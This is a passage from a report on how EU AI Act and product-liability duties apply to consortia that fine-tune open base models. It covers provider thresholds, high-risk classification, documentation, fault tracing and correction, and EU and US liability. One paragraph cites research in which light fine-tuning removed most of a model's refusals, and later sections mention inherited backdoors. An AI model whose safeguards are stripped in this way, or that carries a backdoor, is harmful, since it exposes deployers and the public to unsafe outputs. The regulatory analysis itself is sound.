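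A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and training data. If the base model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the modified model's systemic risks. A modifier below the threshold for becoming a provider has no duties under the model rules. The base developer does not have to document another company's training, so the model rules may not require anyone to report that a domain model no longer refuses some requests the base model refused.

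The threshold does not apply to a company that trains its own base model further. The Commission treats that training as part of the original model's life cycle. Google therefore remains the provider when it turns Gemma 3 into MedGemma, however little training that takes.

The Commission can revise the guidelines, but its website still has the July 2025 version. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities but does not specify which thresholds. The review is more likely to concern the 10²⁵ threshold than the one-third rule, because the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through secondary legislation, while the one-third rule exists only in the guidelines.

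### Whether compute shows a change in risk

A builder can estimate computation before training starts, which makes the threshold easy to apply. Computation also accounts for model size, because training a large model takes more operations than training a small one on the same data. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models and should not be "unduly burdened" for small changes.

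But the amount of computation is a poor measure of whether a model has become less safe. Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals by training it on 100 harmless examples. Even if each example had 1,000 tokens and the model saw it ten times, that would be only a million tokens. This is one fifteen-millionth of the roughly 15 trillion used in the original training, far below the one-third threshold. A builder can also edit the weights directly without further training, as the SPECTRA repair does.

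The European Commission (2025) calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Compute is a better guide to how much new data a modifier has used, which matters for duties such as publishing a summary of the training data. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so a small training run that significantly changed a model's capabilities could still make the modifier a provider, although the guidelines give no example of this.

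The Commission could instead base the rule on behaviour, such as a rise in harmful answers to a fixed set of prompts. That would catch models that have stopped refusing harmful requests, but every small firm that fine-tunes a model would have to run the test, and the random seed could affect the result. For now, a consortium should use the compute threshold to work out its legal status, and test the model itself before and after fine-tuning to decide whether to release it.

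### If the base developer excludes the EU

Some base developers outside Europe may not want the duties of an EU provider. Suppose an American laboratory releases a model only in the United States, and another company builds it into a product for Europe. According to the European Commission, the laboratory still counts as the model's provider in the EU unless it has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the company that brings the product to Europe becomes the model's provider.

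This can give a small company a large responsibility. The one-third threshold does not exempt it, because it becomes the provider by bringing the product to Europe, even if it has not changed the model. The Commission limits a modifier's duties to the modification but sets no such limit here, so the company might have to summarise training data it has never seen.

Meta's Llama 4 licence is a difficult case because it bars EU companies from building on the models but lets them use other companies' finished products. Meta has therefore probably not excluded the EU clearly enough to pass on its role as provider. A consortium with European members should ask the base developer to state its position in writing before training begins.

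### When a company becomes the provider of the product

The Act's strictest product rules apply to high-risk systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, make sure people can oversee it, and have it assessed against the Act's requirements. A company that builds a new system from downloaded weights and sells it under its own name is the provider from the start.

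Article 25 deals with companies that take over or change an existing system. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

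A system's purpose depends on what its provider writes in the instructions, technical documents and advertising. The Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as high-risk. Adding human oversight does not lower the classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still presents the text as a draft.

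*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules. The table shows how they would apply to four products built on domain models.

| Product | Likely provider | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm that detects dangerous faults on a power grid | Company that sells the alarm, or a utility that builds its own | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs outside review | Manufacturer of the device | 2 August 2028 |
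| Tool that scores people's creditworthiness | Company that sells the tool, or a bank that builds its own | 2 December 2027 |
| Legal research tool for judges | Company that sells it to courts, or a court that adapts a tool made for lawyers | 2 December 2027 |

**Power grids.** An AI system for the electricity supply is high-risk if it is a safety component. The Omnibus limits this term to components that are meant to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A tool that only assists users or improves efficiency has no safety function. An alarm for overheating transformers would be high-risk, and a tool that drafts permit applications would not. An assistant that tells technicians how to isolate a line is harder to classify. The seller could describe it as user assistance, but a wrong instruction could kill someone, so a cautious seller would treat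 it as high-risk.

**Medicine.** A medical device that contains or consists of AI is high-risk under the Act if EU device law requires a notified body to review it. The device's manufacturer is then also its provider under the Act. Google refuses to be the manufacturer of products built on MedGemma, which should keep it out of both roles. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the Commission's draft interpretation of the review requirement is broad and could cover products that companies had expected to be exempt. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection. It could then limit some of the Act's duties for products covered by that law, including the duties in Article 25.

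The Act classifies AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect fraud. If several banks share a fraud detector and one of them adapts it to score borrowers, that bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The other banks do not become providers of their own copies.

A tool is high-risk if it helps judges research or interpret the law, but generally not if a law firm uses it for its own research. A company that advertises the tool to "lawyers and courts" therefore takes on the high-risk duties. If the company sells it only to lawyers and a court adapts it for its judges, the court may become the provider. That would be awkward, because a court is unlikely to have the staff to test a language model.

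Most products that reach the EU market before their date in the table are exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the research tool for judges, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption gives builders a reason to launch early. But replacing the base model later could end the exemption, so a consortium that expects to update its product often should prepare for the full rules anyway.

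### Updates and connected systems

A change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, works through several hard-to-classify cases. CERRE's research series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in these rules.

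In one case, a company that sells a system for ranking job applicants replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the company anticipated such an update in its assessment. A builder that expects to change its base model every year should therefore describe the planned changes and their limits at the start, much as American device manufacturers do in their change control plans.

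CERRE also lists changes to filters and safety thresholds among those that can alter a system's risks. If a hospital blocks a topic after discovering dangerous answers, the block might therefore count as an unplanned modification and make the hospital the provider. The original assessment should allow for such emergency changes. If a new assessment is necessary, the EU's general product guidance does not require the provider to repeat tests on unaffected parts.

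CERRE's hospital case is harder because each company follows the rules. A hospital connects four AI systems from different suppliers:

1. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery.
2. System B uses that estimate when it suggests how much anaesthetic to give.
3. System C watches patients after surgery and raises the alarm sooner for those whom System A rated as high-risk.
4. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds.

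System A's supplier then retrains it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The supplier had planned the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But it changes the ratings that Systems B and C receive, and their suppliers tested those systems with the old ratings. Suppose System A used to rate 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates only 120 as high-risk. System C will wait longer before raising the alarm for at least 80 patients, even though nobody has changed System C.

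No supplier clearly becomes the provider of the combined arrangement. Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft would assess complex systems as a whole, which might make the hospital responsible because it connected the four systems. This makes some sense, because only the hospital knows how they fit together. But it cannot test an update properly unless System A's supplier warns it in advance. The hospital's purchase contracts should require notice of every update and enough time to test the whole chain before switching.

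### General-purpose tools at work

Article 25 is easier to apply when a company deliberately builds a new tool. In another of CERRE's cases, a company uses a general chatbot to build a program that ranks job applicants. The chatbot was not high-risk, but recruitment is a high-risk use, so the company becomes the provider of the new program.

It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider when it gives all its employees a general assistant and the personnel department uses it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE gives a similar example of university teachers who use an assistant to write exam questions and sample answers but grade the exams themselves. If such uses triggered Article 25, many ordinary employers and universities would become providers of high-risk systems. CERRE considers that a poor fit with an Act meant to match duties to risk.

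A utility could face the same problem with a power-industry assistant. Managers might buy it to search manuals, and control-room staff might then start asking it which alarm to deal with first. According to Mayer Brown, a tool that only finds relevant data can be exempt under the Commission's draft because it does preparatory work, but one that gives a specific recommendation has a "decisive role". That exemption does not cover safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The utility should state which uses it permits and check its records for other uses, because staff can change how a tool is used without anyone deciding to change its purpose.

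AI agents make it harder still to identify the provider. CERRE describes an assistant that has access to a company's systems and starts doing high-risk work without being instructed to. Article 25 depends on someone changing the system's purpose, and here nobody has clearly done so. The safest solution is for the deployer to restrict the agent's permissions so that it cannot reach high-risk systems without approval.

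The Commission promised two sets of guidelines for 2026, one on responsibilities along the AI value chain and one on substantial modification, according to the notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Neither appears to have been published by early December. Companies that need an answer now have to rely on the Act, the draft on high-risk uses and their own contracts.

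### Dividing duties inside and between companies

EU guidance is more detailed on who manages risk within a single company. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes a commitment to allocate this responsibility, which applies to providers whose models pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider that follows the code assigns responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring how it is managed, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

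The code does not say how to divide this work between companies, but a consortium could adapt its division of work within a single company. A members' committee could oversee safety while the builder manages the risks in the model. The coordinator's staff could monitor the builder's work, and an outside examiner could check whether the arrangement works. A coordinator cannot move another firm's money or replace a manager there who does the job badly, as a board can in its own company, so the contract has to set a budget for safety work and a penalty for leaving it undone.

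In CERRE's paper, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office publish voluntary model contract terms. These would be particularly useful to smaller consortium members, which can rarely negotiate terms with a large base-model developer.

### The contrast with US state law

American state laws on frontier AI target much larger models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its most demanding duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach.

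Training Llama 4 Maverick took about one forty-fifth of that computation, so neither law would cover a consortium that fine-tuned it. The laws also have no equivalent of Article 25. A French utility that turned a general assistant into a fault alarm could become the provider of a high-risk system, but a California utility that did the same would not take on a provider's duties under the state's frontier law.

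## Documents and fault reports passed between the parties

The provider of a product is accountable for a model that other companies trained, so it needs information from them. Reports of faults found in use need to go from the deployer back to whoever can repair the model. The table compares the information each party needs with what EU law entitles it to.

| Recipient and source | What the recipient needs | What EU law provides |
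|---|---|---|
| Builder, from the base developer | Exact version, training data and computation, tests without filters, known faults | A basic description and an outline of the data; for many open models, only a public data summary |
| Builder, from data contributors | Sources, dates, known errors | No specific document |
| Coordinator, from the builder | Data mix, training method, before-and-after tests | No specific document for most domain training |
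| Company selling the product, from the coordinator | Base model, test results, known faults | A written agreement, if the product is high-risk |
| Deployer, from the company selling the product | Tested uses, accuracy, limits, notice of changes | Instructions for use, if the product is high-risk |
| Coordinator, from deployers | Wrong answers, with enough detail to reproduce them | No general duty to report them |

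### What a base developer must hand over

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must prepare a technical file for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The information for those companies must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The provider must offer this information proactively, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

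The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents of the provider's documentation: the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, input and output formats, and the tools needed to integrate it. The provider must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it selected that data. The list does not include safety test results. A builder could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without them, but would have to persuade the provider or the Commission.

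The authorities receive more information than builders. The authorities' file covers the training method, the computation used and the energy consumed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page. Article 53 also requires it to include evaluation results, although Annex XI requires detailed results and adversarial tests only for models with systemic risk. Because the computation figure is required only in the authorities' file, a builder has no express right to it, even though the one-third threshold depends on it.

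The public data summary can partly fill this gap. The AI Office's template asks for the main datasets, the most heavily used websites and the amount of data in broad bands, the highest of which for text is more than 10 trillion tokens. Suppose a model uses 17 billion parameters at a time, like Llama 4 Maverick, and falls in that band. Its training took at least

C ≈ 6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴

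operations, so the threshold is at least 3.4 × 10²³. A builder that trains on 50 billion tokens uses about 1.5% of that and can be confident that it is below the threshold. The summary is less useful for finding contamination. It may name a website that hosts medical exams without showing whether the developer copied a particular question.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025) also promise to document their models on a standard form, which marks each item as meant for companies building on the model, the AI Office or national authorities. They agree to keep the form current and retain old versions until 10 years after the model's release. They also agree to answer further requests from companies building on the model, normally within 14 days, if those companies need the information to understand the model or comply with the AI Act. That promise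 is more valuable to a consortium than the form, because the consortium can ask about the exact hazard that worries its members.

Meta declined to sign the code of practice, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports, so it must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

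Article 53 and the code describe the recipients as providers of AI systems. A builder that trains weights but never offers a product might not qualify as one. The member that plans to sell the product should therefore make the request, and the consortium's contract should let that member share the answer with the builder.

### Why an open licence can mean fewer documents

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the file for authorities or the information for builders. This exemption applies only if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and the model does not pose systemic risk. The developer must still produce the copyright policy and data summary.

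| Base model | Information for builders | File for authorities | Public data summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and open-source licence, no systemic risk | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Restricted licence, no systemic risk | Required | Required | Required |
| Systemic risk, any licence | Required | Required, with detailed evaluations | Required |

The reasoning is that an open model is already transparent. This is true for much of the information on the Annex XII list, since anyone with the files can see the architecture, the number of parameters and the licence. It is much less true for the training data, and the European Commission accepts in its guidelines that an open licence may reveal little about that data. The builder also loses its legal right to an explanation of the model's limitations, and the code's 14-day promise does not apply.

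Llama 4 does not qualify for the exemption as the Commission interprets it. Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and the Commission's guidelines cite such a threshold as an example of a disqualifying restriction. Meta's exclusion of EU-based builders is another obstacle, because the guidelines require access without discrimination by country of origin.

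The ban on operating critical infrastructure might be acceptable by itself, because the Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to the public. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a harder case because its licence requires a security review only for very large companies. The guidelines permit reasonable security checks on users, but a rule based on company size looks similar to Meta's.

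Builders are therefore entitled to more information when the base model has a more restrictive licence. A company building on Llama 4 can expect Annex XII information from Meta, while one building on an Apache-licensed Qwen model cannot demand it from Alibaba. Meta does not have to provide this information yet, because it released Llama 4 before August 2025 and has until August 2027 to comply.

The same test applies to a consortium whose own model is large enough to make it a provider. The consortium would lose the exemption if it gave the weights only to members, whether or not they paid, because the exemption requires public release. It would also lose the exemption if it charged for commercial use or required users to buy support.

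### Written agreements with suppliers

A separate rule may restore some of what the exemption removes. The provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies a model or component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments added AI models to this rule, as the European Commission's *Article 25* page shows. The rule applies from December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties.

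Companies that publish open-source tools and components, such as a program for cleaning data, do not need such an agreement. This exception does not cover general-purpose models, including open-weight language models. The developer of such a model can therefore still need a written agreement with the maker of a high-risk product, even if it does not have to prepare Annex XII documents.

It is unclear how an agreement between the parties would work for downloaded models. A utility that builds a fault alarm on Qwen cannot expect Alibaba to negotiate with everyone who downloads the model. Alibaba could publish standard terms for high-risk uses, or argue that posting weights on a public site does not make it the supplier of a particular product. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, the utility should ask Alibaba for an agreement and keep a record of the reply.

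The rule is easier to apply inside a consortium, where the parties know each other. The company selling the product can require the coordinator to supply test results for each hazard, give it access to the model for its own tests, and respond to fault reports within a fixed time. Both sides have a reason to comply, because the amending law, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows fines for breaches of the rule.

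The same amendments strengthened a company's duties when someone else turns its system into a high-risk one. The company must give the new provider technical documents, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". A consortium should copy that last phrase into its contracts, since it describes the information builders need most and Annex XII does not mention it. The company can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and cautious companies will probably do so.

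### What developers disclose in practice

Most large developers disclose little unless pressed. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering training data, model tests and use after release. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had also changed the indicators. IBM scored 95, so a high score is possible despite commercial secrecy. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek each earned about a third of the points or less, even though anyone can download many of their models.

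Documentation tends to be worse for models further down the chain. In 2024, Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on the public hub Hugging Face and found that about three-quarters had a section on training, but only about 15% had one on evaluation. Rao and colleagues studied some 450,000 cards in 2025 and found that 14% mentioned risks. In 96% of those, the text was copied from a small number of other cards. A hospital reading a warning copied from the base model's card cannot learn from it what medical training changed.

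These figures include many experiments by students and hobbyists, so a commercial supplier should do better than the average. However, Cosine's model card for Lumen Outpost had the same gap.

The record of a model's ancestry is also unreliable. In 2025, Laufer and colleagues traced family trees among nearly two million Hugging Face models, using the base models that uploaders had named. Uploaders can leave the base model blank, so the trees omit an unknown number of descendants. Derived models often had more permissive licences than their bases, sometimes in breach of the original terms. A builder that starts from someone else's fine-tuned model should therefore trace it back to the original release and read that licence too.

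### Tracing a fault to its source

If a technician notices that a power-industry assistant sometimes omits the step of testing a line for voltage, the utility should block the topic at once. The consortium then has to find out which party can make a lasting repair, because the fault could come from the base model, the domain training or the utility's own documents.

1. The utility saves the question, the answer, any retrieved documents, the settings and the exact model version. If the question contains confidential information, the utility writes an equivalent one that produces the same fault.
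2. The coordinator runs the question on the domain model without retrieval or filters. If the fault disappears, the cause is probably in the product, and the company that built the product should investigate.
3. If the fault remains, the builder runs the same question on the base model. A similar failure there suggests an inherited fault. If the base model answers correctly, domain training probably introduced the fault.
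4. The coordinator tells the other deployers, because they have the same weights and may not have noticed the problem.

One run at each step is not enough, because a model's answers vary. If a fault appears in 10% of answers, a single run will miss it nine times out of ten. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 29

The comparison with the base model can also mislead. If the base model answered wrongly because it had not been trained on power lines, the builder's training failed to correct the error, and the base developer would have little reason to treat that as its own fault. An inherited backdoor is different because every builder that used the same version of the base model needs to know about it.

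### Sending a correction to every deployer

When the base developer corrects an inherited fault, each step before deployers can use a corrected model adds a delay. If the builder takes two weeks to notice the correction and five to retrain, testing takes three, and a utility's approval takes six, the utility will use the faulty model for 16 weeks after the base developer fixed the fault.

A builder can sometimes avoid full retraining by transferring the effect of its earlier work. It subtracts the old base weights from the domain weights and adds the difference to the corrected base:

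W_new = W_corrected + (W_domain − W_old)

Fine-tuning changes can be moved between two base models only if both have the same architecture, and the method works best when the versions are closely related. Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had successfully moved such changes between Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. The calculation takes minutes, but it produces a new model that nobody has tested. The fault may also remain if domain training strengthened it. The consortium therefore has to run the whole before-and-after test again.

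It can also be hard to find everyone who needs the correction. A base developer that allows anonymous downloads has no list of users to notify. Meta collects contact details from people who request Llama, so it has a way to warn them. A coordinator should know all its members, but emailing them is not enough. If a notice has a 95% chance of reaching the right person at each of 120 utilities, about six will miss it, and the chance that it reaches all of them is only 0.2%. The coordinator should require an acknowledgement and telephone those that do not reply.

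Under EU law, recalling a system includes taking it out of service or disabling it, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company can therefore recall a product built on open weights even though it cannot retrieve the weights. If a high-risk system does not comply with the Act, its provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform its deployers. Nobody has that duty towards strangers who downloaded the domain model and built nothing high-risk with it.

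If a fault could help an attacker, the timing of its disclosure matters. Software companies often keep a security flaw secret until they have a fix. With open weights, an early public warning exposes deployers that still run the old version, but a long delay leaves users unknown to the coordinator unprotected. The coordinator could warn its members privately, give them a short deadline to add a filter, and then publish a list of the affected versions without the details needed for an attack.

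### Where a party can report a fault

The strictest reporting duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, who must report serious incidents to the national authority. A serious incident leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

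The provider must also investigate and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes, so a builder should save an untouched copy of the weights before attempting a repair. Under this article, makers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

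The duty formally took effect in August 2026, but it probably has little force until the high-risk classification rules begin to apply in December 2027. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, according to its *AI Act* (2025) consultation page. The European Union also requires the Commission to publish guidance by September 2027 on monitoring products after sale.

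These reports go to authorities, and Article 73 does not require the provider to send a copy to the base developer or to other companies using the same model. It also does not cover near misses. If the technician notices the missing voltage test and nobody is hurt, the utility does not have to report the fault under this article, even though it could have killed someone. A consortium should require its members to report near misses because they are more common than accidents and can reveal the same faults.

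Since July 2026, companies that build on general-purpose models have been able to complain to the AI Office about a model provider. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) limits complaints to breaches of the rules for those models, such as missing documents or, for the most advanced models, inadequate risk assessment. The company must identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give reasons for the complaint. The channel is not for getting faults such as a wrong drug dose repaired, although Mätzler calls it a reporting channel. A company using an exempt open model also cannot complain about missing Annex XII information, because the developer did not have to provide it.

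Public vulnerability databases work well for ordinary software. The CVE list gives each flaw a number and normally identifies the affected product and versions, so a bank can search its inventory for them. A consortium should follow the list for the software that runs its model. The list is less suited to flaws in the model's behaviour, because a tendency to invent legal cases can't be traced to a faulty line of code and may appear in only some answers. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, many of them from the news, and the AI Vulnerability Database catalogues weaknesses in models. Neither can alert the makers of every product built on a faulty base model, because no complete register of those products exists.

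The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices. From December 2027, it will require a manufacturer that finds a security vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, to report it to whoever maintains that component. This could cover a backdoor in a base model, if the authorities treat the model as a component. It would not cover an unintended error about a switching procedure, and the law excludes medical devices.

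Longpre and colleagues argued in 2025 for standard reports on AI flaws and a shared centre to pass them to every affected developer. This would help with faults inherited from a base model if builders registered the exact version they used. Until such a centre exists, a coordinator can run a smaller one for its members.

### When the base developer stops maintaining a model

Open weights continue to work after the developer loses interest in them, but the developer may stop issuing corrections and answering questions. A consortium may learn of this only when a fault report goes unanswered.

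A consortium that uses Llama 4 should plan as if Meta will not release a corrected version. Meta has dropped an older Llama version from its download page and released its newer open model, Muse Glimmer, under another name and licence. Meta may not have abandoned Llama 4, but the Llama 4 licence does not oblige it to maintain the model.

The consortium then has three choices. It can keep the old base and pay the builder to repair faults, which works for missing refusals and wrong facts but leaves the model further behind newer ones each year. It can move to a new base and reuse its domain data and test questions. This requires another licence check, new domain training and a full set of tests, and a high-risk product may also need a new legal assessment unless the original one already covered the change. Or it can retire the model, which may be the best choice if only a few members still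 use it.

Before members depend on the model, they should agree on a contract that specifies the minimum period of support, who pays for a change of base model, and how long deployers may keep the old version. The contract should also give members the weights, training code and test records if the builder goes out of business. Otherwise they could still run the model but would struggle to repair it.

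### A responsibility table for a sample consortium

Suppose a research institute coordinates a consortium of 40 utilities. A start-up trains an Apache-licensed base model on the utilities' documents, and the institute publishes the weights. One member sells a product built on the model, and an outside laboratory checks each release. The parties could attach this table to their contract.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who receives it | What triggers an update |
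|---|---|---|---|
| Base model record: exact files, licence, saved copy | Start-up | Institute, product seller | New base version or licence |
| Base developer's data summary, tests and answers to questions | Base developer; start-up collects them | Institute, laboratory | New document, correction or unanswered request |
| Data record: sources, dates, permissions, known errors | Each utility that contributes data | Start-up, institute | Outdated procedure or withdrawn permission |
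| Training record: data mix, method, computation | Start-up | Institute, laboratory | Every training run |
| Before-and-after safety results | Start-up runs the test; institute keeps the prompts and sets the limits | Laboratory, product seller, utilities | Any change to weights or numerical precision |
| Independent check, including tampering tests | Laboratory | Institute, which needs a pass before release | Every public release |
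| Model card with known faults | Institute | Utilities, product seller, public | New test result or confirmed fault |
| Product tests and instructions for use | Product seller | Utilities | New model, filter, data source or intended use |
| Local test and list of permitted uses | Each utility | Its staff; summary to institute | New product version or local procedure |
| Fault or near-miss report | Whoever finds the fault, usually a utility | Product seller and institute within one working day; start-up and, if inherited, base developer | New example or cause |
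| Correction notice with affected versions | Institute | Every utility and product seller, who must acknowledge it | Confirmed serious fault, then again when a repair is ready |
| Serious-incident report, where the law requires one | Product seller, as provider | National authority; copy to institute | New findings from the investigation |
| Plan for replacing or retiring the base model | Institute and start-up | Utilities, product seller | Yearly review, or signs that the base developer has stopped support |

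## Who pays when the model causes harm

A consortium's members can agree by contract on who will test and repair a model, but a person injured by the model is not a party to those contracts and relies on liability law. In the EU, that law will soon apply to most companies that commercially supply the product or its parts. A company that loses equipment or money because of the model has fewer claims against the model's makers and usually recovers only what its contracts allow.

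### Claims for injury in the EU

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies first place on the EU market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software. The new one names software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable without fault. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

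Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, the text agreed before signature), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a frank model card does not protect the manufacturer from liability.

Four kinds of company matter most to a consortium:

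- The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, has it developed or puts their name on it. A utility that builds an assistant for its own use also counts.
- The maker of a defective component is liable if the product's manufacturer built the component in or agreed to its use. A domain model inside an assistant would normally be a component.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it to use, becomes a manufacturer itself.
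- An importer is liable alongside a manufacturer based outside the EU.

If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them. That company can then seek contributions from the others under national law. A small software firm can protect itself by getting the company that integrates its software to waive this right. But no contract can reduce what the injured person may claim.

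Read literally, the rule on modifiers could make the developer of an open base model liable for faults introduced by builders it has never heard of. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an Apache licence authorises everyone to modify the model. A court might well reject this literal reading. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by failing to prohibit it, but an open licence expressly permits modification.

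Courts can also help claimants with evidence by ordering a company to disclose relevant records, and they presume a defect if the company refuses. They can presume a defect when one is likely but excessively difficult to prove, and the recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty. A deployer that saved the question, the answer and the model version has a much better chance of showing that someone else caused the fault.

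Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it is much more useful to a patient than to a bank's borrower or a lawyer's client. A client who loses a case because a legal model missed a precedent would have to claim under other law, for example against the lawyer.

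Older products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The original Llama 4 weights therefore fall under the old rules, but a domain model that a consortium builds from them and releases in 2027 would probably fall under the new ones.

Each country must also pass its own law to carry out the Directive. Germany's parliament did so in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. An injured Austrian generally cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company, so the old law may apply there for a while.

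A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it did not expect governments to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

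### Free models and the companies that use them

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the software's author, is liable for the software's defects. A hospital supplier that builds on a university's free model could therefore have to pay for a fault the university introduced.

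Releasing a model for free does not by itself make the release non-commercial. The exemption applies most easily to a university that publishes a research model, and less easily to a large company that gives away weights to attract cloud customers or to a non-profit coordinator whose members pay fees. The recitals presume that non-profits normally act outside business, but software supplied for a price is commercial.

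It is also unclear whether every open-weight model is open-source software in this sense. The recitals describe open-source software as software whose source code is public and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Many developers publish weights without the training code, and some restrict who may use the weights.

### Claims for injury in the United States

State law governs most American injury claims. An injured person can sue for negligence if someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm. A builder that skipped a safety test other builders normally run would find it hard to argue that it took reasonable care.

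A coordinator that takes responsibility for safety can acquire a legal duty of care. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against a trade association whose standards had not required a test that might have kept HIV-infected blood from a patient. The association had not supplied the blood, but blood banks relied on its standards. Courts elsewhere have disagreed about when trade bodies owe such a duty. Careful testing makes a claim against a coordinator less likely and gives it a good defence if one is brought, even though the case might tempt it to avoid testing altogether.

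Product liability applies to companies in the business of supplying products. A claimant can argue that the product had a manufacturing fault, that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, or that the warnings were inadequate.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, holds the supplier of a component liable only if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially took part in fitting it into a product and that integration made the product defective. A laboratory that only published a sound general model would probably not be liable for a defective medical product built on it. A backdoor in the published weights, however, would be a defect in the component itself. A laboratory that helped the consortium train and integrate the model would also be more likely to be liable than one that only posted it online.

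A patient or client can sue the professional for malpractice by showing that the professional fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague. Following a model's advice is not a defence by itself. In a 2021 experiment with 2,000 American adults acting as jurors, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found that doctors faced less risk of liability if they accepted an AI's advice to give standard care than if they rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice gave no similar protection. The experiment was a survey rather than a real trial, but it suggests that doctors cannot avoid liability simply by rejecting a model's advice.

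### Whether a wrong answer is a defective product

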